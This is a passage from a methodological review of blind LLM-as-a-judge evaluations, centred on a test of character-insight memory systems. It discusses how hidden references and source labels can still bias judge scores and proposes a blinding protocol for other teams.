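Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the blind test and don't report how many insights the judge rated for each system. The evaluation set has 2,156 queries about 138 characters, which allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. Suppose each system contributed one insight per query and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two systems would be about 0.04 points. But insights about the same character probably resemble each other. In the extreme case, where each character counts as one observation, the margin would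 be about 0.14 points.

The gap of 0.33 between DualMem-RL and PreMem\* is larger than either margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.05 between DualMem-RL and DualMem-SFT is less certain. Zhang and colleagues cite this smaller gap, along with the difference in insight recall, as a sign that reinforcement learning generalises better than fine-tuning. The blind test adds little support for that claim unless it included many independent observations.

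A confidence interval of this kind reflects only chance variation in the sample, and would not reveal whether the judge consistently scores one system too high. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of how well models forecast events, gives an idea of how far a judge and a person can differ on a similar scale. Human raters and an LLM judge used the same rubric to score the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events from 1 to 5. Their scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's. That is fairly close agreement for a single item, but 0.42 points is also about the full range of the averages in Appendix G. Random differences largely cancel out over many insights, but a consistent difference of that size in one system's favor would not, and could account for its entire lead.

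Zhang and colleagues report no human check of the three-part rubric. They did compare GPT-5.1's ratings with those of two human annotators on 200 queries and found correlations of 0.82 and 0.84, but those were ratings of the character's replies, on criteria that included how informative and engaging each reply was. A judge could rate replies well and still be poor at deciding whether two remarks in a long conversation support a particular motive. In *LLJ Cards*, a list of 45 questions for documenting LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often assume a judge validated in one study will work for a different task.

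It is also unclear how they chose the "relevant conversation excerpts". Each conversation in the main evaluation has about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the choice matters. The judge may have received the passages with the two planted facts. An insight based on another part of the conversation would then look unsupported, even if it was correct. Or the judge may have received the facts that the system itself had linked to the insight, since DualMem stores such links. Each system would then have helped select the evidence for its own assessment, and a remark that contradicted the insight might have been missing.

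Omissions like these are common. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges for medical tasks. In 13 of them, no experts validated the judge. Only 40% of the studies shared their prompts, and 20% reported the model version. Zhang and colleagues name the judge and its temperature and define each criterion, but they don't describe in Appendix G how a 3 differs from a 4. Their initial code release was not enough to repeat the test. As of May 2026, they had released scripts for recall and for judging replies but listed none for the blind test, and they had not yet released the dataset or the trained models.

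Rating insights one at a time also doesn't measure how many a system missed, and more detailed reporting would not fix this. Suppose one system stores two insights, each rated 4.8, and another stores the same two plus eight more, each rated 4.2. The second system has more good insights, but its average is lower, at 4.32.

This could matter for DualMem-SFT, because its training data included cases with too little evidence, where the correct output was no insight. Omitting insights in such cases is useful, but it also raises the average by removing weak ones. The modified prompts for O-Mem and PreMem may not have made them omit weak insights as often. DualMem's high recall suggests that it did not do well in the blind test merely by producing few insights, though the number of insights per conversation would have been more direct evidence.

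### A protocol for other teams

A team that wants to run a similar test on its own system could follow these steps:

1. List the role of every model involved. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates models that evaluate the output of other models from models that annotate text. Note also which models supplied a training signal. At least one judge should have had no part in writing the annotations or training the systems.
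2. Choose the comparison systems, including a version of the new system without the training. Collect all the insights before any judging begins and don't change them afterwards, a rule that *SGHA* also followed.
3. Put every insight in the same format, remove the names of the systems and shuffle the order. Nobody should use the key that links insights to systems until the scores are final.
4. Give the judge the source evidence. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the weakest judge with the source document was more accurate than the best judge without it. If the conversation is too long, select excerpts by a rule that doesn't depend on which system wrote the insight, and include passages that might count against it.
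5. Describe what each score means. In *SGHA*, for instance, a 5 is a plausible idea that lacks important assumptions or definitions, and a 7 is a strong formulation with a clear structure. Try the rubric on a small set of random and difficult cases, as Chehbouni and colleagues recommend. The mistaken insight about the manuscript restorer would be a good difficult case. Make any changes to the rubric at this stage, before the judge scores the real outputs.
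6. Run the judge and keep a record of the exact model version, the date, the full prompt and the settings.
7. Ask people to rate a sample from every system with the same rubric. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) offers a good model, with three raters who didn't know which LLM was behind each text or what score the judge had given. The researchers then compared the judge with the raters separately for GPT and Claude models, which can reveal a judge that is too generous to one of them. In one example by Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled items were needed for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1, so a handful of ratings per system will not be enough.
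8. Publish the number of insights per conversation and how often each score occurred, as well as the averages. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations or characters, because insights from the same source are not independent. Report separately how much each system missed, for example by asking experts to read some of the conversations and name any important insight that the system failed to write.

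## Hiding the reference while showing the evidence

The first premise of the blind test is that a judge cannot reward a match with references it cannot see. This is true of direct comparison, but the judge may still pick up what the annotators wrote from other parts of its prompt or from its training. Hiding the references may also make the scores less accurate, because a reference can help a judge recognise a wrong answer.

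### What changes when the reference is gone

When the prompt doesn't include a reference, the judge can't score an insight by how closely it resembles one. In the case of the woman with tuberculosis, the judge has no reason to credit "emotional discomfort" for its familiar wording, or to mark down the explanation about infecting the other singers because it isn't in the annotations. That explanation would be at a disadvantage under the prompt in which Shi and colleagues tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

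Hiding the reference can also raise scores overall. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compares two LLM judges' decisions on the same voice agent responses, with and without the reference. Both judges gave higher scores without it, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The judges may have accepted valid alternatives to the reference or overlooked mistakes, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. If the increase is the same for every system, it doesn't affect a comparison between them.

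### Finding errors in news summaries

Kumar and colleagues tested how adding a reference affects a judge that already has the source evidence. They used 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset in which people had labelled each sentence as correct or faulty. The summaries contained 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash read every summary and reported the errors it found under four conditions, which differed only in what accompanied the summary: nothing, the original article, a human-written reference summary of that article, or both texts.

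The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
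| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

With nothing to check against, the judge flagged almost every sentence. When given the article, it missed a few more errors but avoided most of the false alarms. The reference summary alone did not help, and adding it to the article brought most of the false alarms back. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were faulty, rose from 0.544 to 0.739 with the article but fell to 0.579 with both texts, so adding the reference cancelled 82% of the gain.

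Kumar and colleagues think this happens because two good summaries of an article can select different facts. If a correct sentence reports something that the reference leaves out, the judge flags it as unsupported. A judge with both texts could have checked the article, but its false-alarm rate was much closer to that of the judge with only the reference. The researchers suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, though they didn't test this.

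A correct sentence missing from the reference summary is much like a sound insight missing from the annotations, so the result supports hiding the reference from a judge of insights. But the judge in the experiment had to find errors, not rate insights. Of the three criteria that Zhang and colleagues use, that task resembles only evidential grounding, not specificity or persona plausibility. Unlike a summary sentence, an insight also goes beyond restating its source.

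The result also comes from one judge and one dataset. Repeating the two conditions with a reference gave nearly identical scores, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. A small language model decided whether each complaint referred to a labelled error, and no person checked its decisions. The reference-only judge also scored slightly lower than the judge given nothing under a stricter method based on the text the judge quoted.

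Kumar and colleagues found the opposite effect on HaluEval QA, a set of questions with one correct answer each. On 500 pairs of correct and wrong answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer. It was 0.852 with a supporting text, 0.919 with the reference answer instead, and about 0.903 with both. Part of the reference's advantage over the supporting text arises because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept. The advantage was smaller on wrong answers, where the judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the supporting text. They conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer but harms when there are many others.

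### When a judge needs the reference

A judge without a reference can be almost useless on questions with a definite answer. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote and answered 160 questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, experts marked the 1,200 responses, and five of the models then judged the same responses.

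Cohen's kappa measured agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When GPT-4o graded single responses to questions it had answered wrongly, kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with one written by an expert. On questions it had answered correctly, the reference raised kappa only from 0.46 to 0.59, so the reference mainly supplied knowledge that the judge lacked.

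The reference helped only when it was correct, though. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references that people had edited to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with the experts' references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the faulty ones. Faulty references are not rare. Of the 40 that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Even a sound insight will lead a judge to reject good responses if it is one of several sound readings and the judge treats it as the only right answer.

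Evidence from creative and professional writing is harder to reconcile with the news summaries, because many different texts can be good in both cases. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with a background in writing to rate texts by nine models. They checked how often GPT-5.2, as the judge, preferred the same text in a pair as these experts did. For complete texts written from a short instruction, agreement was 92% with the full prompt. It fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference, which is little better than guessing.

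One reason is that this task has no source evidence. Without the reference, the judge has only an instruction of a few dozen words to check the text against. The loss was smallest (88% to 72%) when models filled a gap in an existing text and the judge could read the surrounding passages. It was larger when models expanded an outline (88% to 64%) or revised a draft (90% to 64%). This pattern is consistent with context partly replacing a reference, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues used only 50 instructions for each.

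The experts may also have been using the reference. In their guidelines for the gap-filling task, Feng and colleagues told raters to read the reference and treat it as worth four points out of five. Their prompt for the judge on that task sets the same reference at six out of ten. If the raters and the judge both compare texts with the reference, hiding it from the judge alone will lower their agreement, even if the judge's assessments are reasonable. The published guidelines cover only gap-filling, so it isn't clear how far this applies to the drop from 92% to 56%.

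Shi and colleagues found a smaller benefit when 11 judges chose between two responses to an instruction. With the researchers' own prompts, the judges agreed with human preferences 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time with one written by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges. Agreement was only 74.0% and 74.8% with two earlier prompts that included the reference but gave less guidance on using it.

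When Shi and colleagues told the judges simply to pick the response more similar to the reference, accuracy was 77.7%, still higher than without the reference. So in this task, resemblance to a good answer is useful evidence of quality, and hiding the reference discards that evidence. For insights, it is disputed whether resemblance indicates quality, and a test that relies on resemblance can't settle that question.

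| Study and task | What else the judge had | Without the reference | With the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues, errors in news summaries | The article | 0.769 balanced accuracy | 0.618 |
| Kumar and colleagues, questions with one answer | The question and a supporting text | 0.852 balanced accuracy | 0.903 |
| Krumdick and colleagues, questions GPT-4o got wrong | The question | 0.16 kappa | 0.81 |
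| Feng and colleagues, complete texts | A short instruction | 56% agreement | 92% |
| Shi and colleagues, choosing between two responses | The instruction | 73.7% accuracy | 79.1% |

A reference seems to help most when few answers are acceptable or when the judge has nothing else to check an answer against. Neither is true of rating insights from a conversation, because several readings may be sound and the judge has the excerpts. The news-summary experiment is therefore the closest match, and its results support hiding the reference. A direct test would repeat its four conditions with insights that experts had rated from the conversation alone.

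### How good a judge can be without a reference

Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that a judge with no reference compares an answer with the one it would have given. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, calculate how accurate such a judge could be. They measure this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

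Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, one of which is correct. The judge first works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, the judge's competence. If the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the other *k* − 1 answers. The judge then accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own answer.

Such a judge accepts a correct candidate whenever its own answer is correct, which happens with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1), the chance that the judge is wrong divided by the number of wrong answers it could have chosen.

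For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUC depends on the difference between these two probabilities. The judge ranks a pair correctly if it accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one, and gets half credit if it treats them alike. Adding up the cases gives

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})\big).$$

For this judge the difference is *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1), which simplifies to (*ck* − 1)/(*k* − 1). Substituting it gives

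$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}.$$

A judge that correctly answers half of a set of four-option questions (*c* = 0.5, *k* = 4) accepts 50% of correct candidates and about 16.7% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.667. If it answered only a quarter correctly, as it would by guessing, the AUC would be exactly 0.5. With free-text answers, two models rarely make the same mistake independently because so many mistakes are possible. The probability of accepting a wrong candidate then approaches zero, and the AUC approaches (1 + *c*)/2, or 0.75 when *c* = 0.5.

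In practice, models often share mistakes. Chen and colleagues use the term collusion rate, written *ρ*, for the probability that the judge's own answer matches a candidate that is wrong. The term doesn't imply any deliberate cooperation. With this rate in place of the assumption of random mistakes, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho).$$

In the four-option example, random mistakes give *ρ* ≈ 0.167. If shared mistakes raise *ρ* to 0.3, the AUC falls from 0.667 to 0.6. At *ρ* = 0.5, the judge accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, although it can still answer half the questions correctly itself. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the first formula as an upper limit.

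They tested this limit by having judges answer the questions and then grade another model's answers. Claude Sonnet answered 26.7% of five-option research mathematics questions correctly, which gives a limit of 0.542. Its observed AUC was 0.489, no better than guessing. On free-text factual questions, it answered 56.7% correctly, which gives a limit of 0.783, and its observed AUC was 0.735.

Four of the five comparisons stayed within the limit. Claude Haiku exceeded it on graduate-level science, with an AUC of 0.794 against a limit of 0.694. That AUC pooled answers to different questions, so the judge could have raised it by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions, whatever the answer. Reading the candidate's reasoning may also have helped the judge solve questions it couldn't answer alone.

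Chen and colleagues apply the formula only to questions with a single answer that a judge grades without a rubric or external evidence. A judge with either one can assess an answer without solving the problem. It can check, for instance, whether a calculation has the right units or whether a passage contains a claimed event, so the formula would underestimate its accuracy. Open-ended tasks also have no natural value of *k*. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had both a rubric and excerpts when it rated insights, so the formula doesn't set a limit on its accuracy there.

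The same concern could still apply to part of the judge's decision. The excerpts can show that the neighbours have been avoiding the woman with tuberculosis, but they don't establish whether she fears stigma or fears infecting others. The judge may then favour the explanation it would have written itself. In that case, hiding the reference would replace the annotator's preferred interpretation with the judge's, and a sound but unusual insight could be underrated either way.

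Another result from HaluEval QA suggests that judges do something like this. Without any supporting text, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Removing the question raised balanced accuracy by 0.145. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to expect a particular answer, which it used as an internal reference. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

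Krumdick and colleagues' data show that a judge does more than compare responses with its own answer. They gave each judge its own answer as the reference while it compared two responses. On questions the judge had answered wrongly, its agreement with the experts was lower than with no reference for four of the five judges and unchanged for the fifth. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own answer. If a judge had already been relying entirely on its own answer, adding that answer to the prompt should not have reduced its agreement with the experts.

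### How a hidden reference can leak back

Annotations can influence a judge that never sees them if they determine which evidence it receives. This is a particular risk with RoleMemo because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the supporting facts to fit each insight, and Zhang and colleagues checked that each piece of evidence appeared in only one turn of the conversation. They don't explain how they chose the excerpts they gave GPT-5.1. If they used their records of these turns, the reference would have determined what the judge could verify.

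Giving a judge the wrong evidence can be worse than giving it none. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on answers to questions based on retrieved passages, but gave it the passages for a different question. It reported 20.9 false errors per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. Passages from the same conversation would be less misleading, but a judge that lacks the relevant remark may still confidently reject a good insight.

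Showing the whole conversation avoids the selection problem but may not help the judge much. On summaries of long documents, giving Kumar and colleagues' judge the full source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Selecting passages by their closeness to the output worked better on the retrieved-passage questions. When the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

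This kind of selection doesn't use the annotations, but it would be less reliable for insights. An insight about stigma may share few words with a remark about neighbours, so a search for similar sentences could miss the evidence. Another option is to collect the passages relevant to any system's insight about a character and show the judge the same set each time. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint would also let people check which evidence the judge used. In Kumar and colleagues' test, this reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by only half a percentage point.

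DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote remarks into the conversations specifically to support each reference insight, and better selection can't change that. A competing insight has only the rest of the conversation to support it, which may be one reason the reference annotations scored highest for evidential grounding. Real interviews and logs don't have this problem, because nobody wrote them to fit an interpretation.

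A judge may also have read the reference annotations during training. This is unlikely for GPT-5.1, which dates from 2025, because the paper that introduced RoleMemo appeared only in May 2026. It becomes a risk if another team repeats the test with a newer judge. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet answered 62.6% of the questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, and 54.7% on similar questions from a newer and less familiar one. The gap gives a rough idea of how much exposure might matter, though some of it may reflect differences between the two sets of questions.

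Prompt instructions may not override what a judge has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the reference provided. The judges often relied on their own knowledge instead, which made their grading much less reliable, and common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. A judge that remembers a reference annotation could likewise use it even when the prompt says to consider only the excerpts. Private annotations, or annotations written after the judge's release, avoid this risk.

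**Labels and instructions in the prompt.** A rubric that repeats the annotators' guidelines can bring their preferences back into the prompt, and even a single label can affect a score. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) tested three judges on the output of systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Each judge saw both entries and the system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported it. When Ravideshik and Kejriwal reversed the decision and left the entries unchanged, the score moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset, even though a detailed prompt told the judge to rely only on the evidence.

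The judges also did poorly at telling correct decisions from wrong ones. Their AUC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where values below 0.5 mean that wrong decisions tended to get higher scores than correct ones. When the models saw no decision and predicted whether the entries matched, the AUC was 0.98 to 1.00 for one group of systems on databases with distinctive names.

These results are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because the label was the system's decision, not the correct answer, and the judge's task was to rate that decision. A good judge should change its score when the decision changes. Removing the label also changed the task from checking a decision to making one, so the higher AUC can't be attributed to the missing label alone. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's example pairs an entry for the film *The Fast and the Furious* with one for the whole series. The judge rated the correct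 "non-match" decision 3 out of 10, but without the label the model also wrongly predicted a match.

A test of insights should remove any label that could indicate quality instead of telling the judge to ignore it. GPT-5.1 rated both the reference annotations and the systems' insights, so a heading such as "gold insight" would have revealed which ones were meant to be correct. File names, identification numbers and fields that only the annotations contain could also reveal this.

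Researchers can check for leakage before running the test. They could give a separate model everything in the judge's prompt except the candidate insight and ask it to write its own insight. They could then repeat this with excerpts chosen without the annotations and compare both sets of insights with the references. If the insights written from the original excerpts match the references much more closely, those excerpts are probably pointing the judge towards the annotators' reading.

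## Hiding which method produced the insight

The second premise of the blind test is that a judge cannot favour a method if it isn't told which one produced the insight. Zhang and colleagues withheld the systems' names from GPT-5.1. This was sensible because a label can change a judge's score even when the text stays the same. But an insight's wording or layout may still reveal which system wrote it.

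### Why a label can change a score

A judge can rarely be certain how good a short insight is, and a label adds information about what to expect. Suppose the judge's impression of the text alone is worth a score of *x*, the quality it associates with the named source is *m*, and it combines them with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = wx + (1-w)m.$$

If *w* is 0.8 and the judge associates one system with insights one point better than another's, the same insight will score 0.2 points higher under the first system's name. The name probably matters more when the text is hard to assess, for example when the judge has to infer a motive from a long conversation.

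People often rely on reputation when they have little else to go on. That can be reasonable, but it is circular in a test meant to find out which system is better. GPT-5.1 is older than DualMem, so it is unlikely to associate that name with any level of quality. Labels such as "our method" and "baseline", or the name of a well-known model, would be more likely to bias it.

### Experiments that change only the label

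In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. The same models then judged the posts with no model names, the correct names or wrong names. Claude picked its own post as the best 47% of the time without names and 60% with the correct ones. The figure fell to 18% when its posts were labelled "Gemini".

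Ratings on a 0-to-10 scale were steadier than choices between posts and moved by at most 12 percentage points. A slight preference can decide a choice, so choices exaggerate small differences. The ratings are the better guide here because GPT-5.1 rated insights one at a time. The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because the study used only ten titles and gives no confidence intervals.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of source labels without model names, which have reputations, or a recognisable writing style like that of blog posts. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, so they wrote no text. The models then rated these sets from 1 to 7 on criteria such as originality and coherence. The prompt described each set as the judge's own selection or as another language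 model's, whether or not this was true. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average when the set was labelled as the judge's own, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, which judges rated from 1 to 10. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

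Even a filename can act as a label. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave three models four unpublished texts under names such as "Document_from_Claude" and asked them to score each text from 0 to 10. Average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but scores for a single text differed by up to 0.85 depending on the filename. Compared with a neutral filename, one containing a rival company's model name raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores by 0.28 points but lowered Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.18.

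In a second study, with 90 model-written texts, all three judges scored the texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a person's. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that both people and LLM judges trust the same content more when it is labeled as human-written. However, the effect differed between models in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where attributing a statement to an LLM lowered Mistral's agreement with it by 0.85% compared with no attribution, but raised o3-mini's by 0.6%.

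The table gives these effects as a share of each scale's range. DualMem-RL's lead of 0.33 points over PreMem\* is 8% of the range, so a visible label could have accounted for much of that lead.

| Study | What changed | Effect on ratings, as a share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saraf and colleagues | Model names on blog posts | Up to 12% |
| Chae and colleagues, story elements | "Your own" or "another language model" | 7% on average |
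| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | The same labels | 2% on average |
| Popov | Filenames | Mostly 1–2% on average, up to 8.5% for one text |
| *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* | "A person" or "an LLM", compared with no source | Under 1% |

Researchers can't easily measure such a bias once and subtract it. Popov found that only about 18% of the label-related variance in Sonnet 5.5's scores was consistent across the model-written texts. The rest depended on which label was paired with which text. The bias also varied with the software used. For one text, the filename with "Claude" in it raised Sonnet 5.5's score by 0.69 points in the main experiment, but by only 0.01 in a similar run through different software.

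Telling judges how a system reached its output can have a similar effect. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models answer questions after reading the views of six named people. Judges rated each answer twice, once with those views in the prompt and once without. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate answers higher when the views it saw were all correct and lower when they were all wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o, showed the opposite pattern, and a sixth hardly changed. Averaging across the judges could hide these shifts.

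Unlike a name, the six views contain claims about the question, so a judge may have good reason to consider them. In a test of insights, the equivalent would be the system's reasoning or intermediate notes, but a judge can assess an insight without seeing these. Guerra and colleagues suggest that future judges could first rate an answer blind, then report whether the extra context changes the rating.

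### Human raters and clinical trials

Descriptions of a model also influence people's ratings of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 participants each worked with one of six LLMs after reading a page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using it, those told it was a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those told it was a weaker one. The gap narrowed but did not close after three tasks with the model, although the description had no effect on the quality of the work they produced. Participants rated a model as a whole, so the effect might be smaller for experts who score individual insights.

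This problem has been known for longer in clinical trials, where a doctor who knows which patients received a new treatment may see more improvement in them. One often-cited trial, by Noseworthy and colleagues, tested plasma exchange for multiple sclerosis and found a significant benefit only in the assessments by neurologists who knew which treatment each patient had received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) warn in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that this result was inconsistent over time and appeared for only one of the two treatments tested.

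More general evidence comes from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. The odds ratio here compares the odds of failure in the treatment group with those in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. Unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.50, unblinded assessors would typically report about 0.32.

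The two groups of assessors still agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Reclassifying so few would have been enough because the errors mostly favoured the treatment. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but only 18% fewer among controls. Similarly, an LLM judge could agree with experts about most insights and still unfairly favour one system.

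In 2025, Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues found a somewhat smaller exaggeration of 29% in 66 trials with 9,451 patients. Comparisons between separate trials are less clear. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) combined four such studies and found almost no difference between trials with and without blinded assessors (a ratio of 1.01). But those studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, which an assessor's bias can hardly affect. Separate trials also differ in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) therefore rates the evidence from comparisons within a trial as moderate certainty and the evidence from separate trials as low. The label experiments resemble the within-trial comparisons because they keep the text the same.

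The medical percentages don't transfer to LLM judges, which have no patients or careers at stake, but the practical advice does. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that no analysis can reliably correct the bias afterwards, which fits Popov's finding that label effects vary from text to text.

### Full blinding in practice

The judging procedure in *SGHA* is a good example of how to hide the method. The researchers first fixed the set of outputs, 15 research problems from their own system and 15 from each of three comparison systems. They put every problem into a packet with the same fields, including a title, a problem statement, assumptions and risks. If a system had not produced a field, they entered "not provided".

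Each judge first scored some calibration examples, from vague topics to well-grounded formal problems, so that the researchers could check whether it applied the rubric as intended. They do not report the results, which would show how well the panel can tell good work from bad. In a similar check by Guerra and colleagues, judges who did not have the correct answer gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers an average of 2.32.

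Five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Moonshot AI and Google, then scored the SGHA packets from 0 to 10 on ten criteria. All received the same prompt, which told them to use only the text in the packet. The researchers matched the scores to the systems only after the judging ended.

Even so, anyone who knew what to look for could tell SGHA's packets from the others without error. All 15 contained a formal problem statement, assumptions and notes on ambiguous terms, and no packet from the other systems contained any of these.

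The rubric also directly limited scores when fields were missing. A packet without notes on ambiguity, for example, could score at most 6 for handling ambiguity. SGHA averaged 5.99 for overall quality, and its closest competitor, AI-Scientist-v2 with Claude Opus, averaged 5.84. SGHA led on all five criteria with a limit tied to a particular field, while the competitor led on the other four (clarity, technical specificity, nontriviality and scope). A research problem with no stated assumptions may deserve a lower score, but even with the names hidden, the scores don't show whether the judges rewarded the content of SGHA's extra fields or just their presence.

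### Guessing the method from the text

Hróbjartsson and colleagues met the same difficulty in medicine. They excluded trials in which assessors had clearly learned which treatment patients received, for instance because ceramic material from it was visible on an X-ray. In a written insight, the equivalent clues are length, layout, field names and stock phrases. Popov notes that favourite words and sentence rhythm are harder to remove than a filename. In RoleMemo's reference insight about the woman with tuberculosis, her withdrawal "stems from" one thing, "not" another. If that pattern is common in the references, judges could use it to identify a system trained on them.

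Rating insights one at a time, in separate conversations, makes it harder for a judge to recognise which system produced them, because the judge sees less of each system's output at once. Similarly, the classifier in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* recognised annotators far more reliably from many annotations than from one.

A team can test how much the text reveals by asking a model to guess the method:

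1. Take the insights exactly as the judge receives them, with equal numbers from each system and the same characters or records for all.
2. Give the model labelled examples for some of the characters, then ask it to name the system behind insights about the others. Using different characters prevents it from relying on the topic.
3. Compare its accuracy with chance. With four systems and 400 independent insights, random guessing would usually give between 21% and 29% correct.
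4. Repeat the test with only the length or only the layout to find out which clues matter.

Above-chance accuracy means that the text contains information about its source, but not that the judge uses this information when scoring or that its scores are biased. One system may simply write better insights, and the model could guess the source from their quality. Chae and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell which of ten models had chosen a set of story elements 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet with the labels hidden, judges did not give their own sets higher overall scores after the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets and adjusted for the sets' quality and each judge's strictness.

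Unless the guessing model is capable of noticing clues, chance-level accuracy is weak evidence that the method is hidden. A team can check this by adding an obvious clue to some insights and seeing whether the model notices it.

The likely size of the bias depends on how often the judge recognises a system and how strongly it reacts. Suppose a test compares two systems, and the judge correctly identifies the source of an insight with probability *a*. Let *δ* be the difference in score when the same insight has the first system's name on it instead of the second's. If the judge's own guess affects its score as much as a printed name would, the first system gains an unfair lead of

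$$\text{bias} = (2a-1)\delta.$$

With *a* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.2, the bias is 0.08 points. For this bias to explain DualMem-RL's whole lead over PreMem\* at the same *a*, *δ* would have to be about 0.83 on a 1-to-5 scale, which is implausibly large for two names that GPT-5.1 had probably never seen. Zhang and colleagues report neither *a* nor *δ*, but a team could estimate *δ* by having the judge rate the same insights with correct and incorrect names.

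This calculation covers only favouritism towards a system that the judge recognises. A judge may also give higher scores to certain wording no matter who wrote it, and hiding the method can't prevent that.

### Rewriting every output in one format

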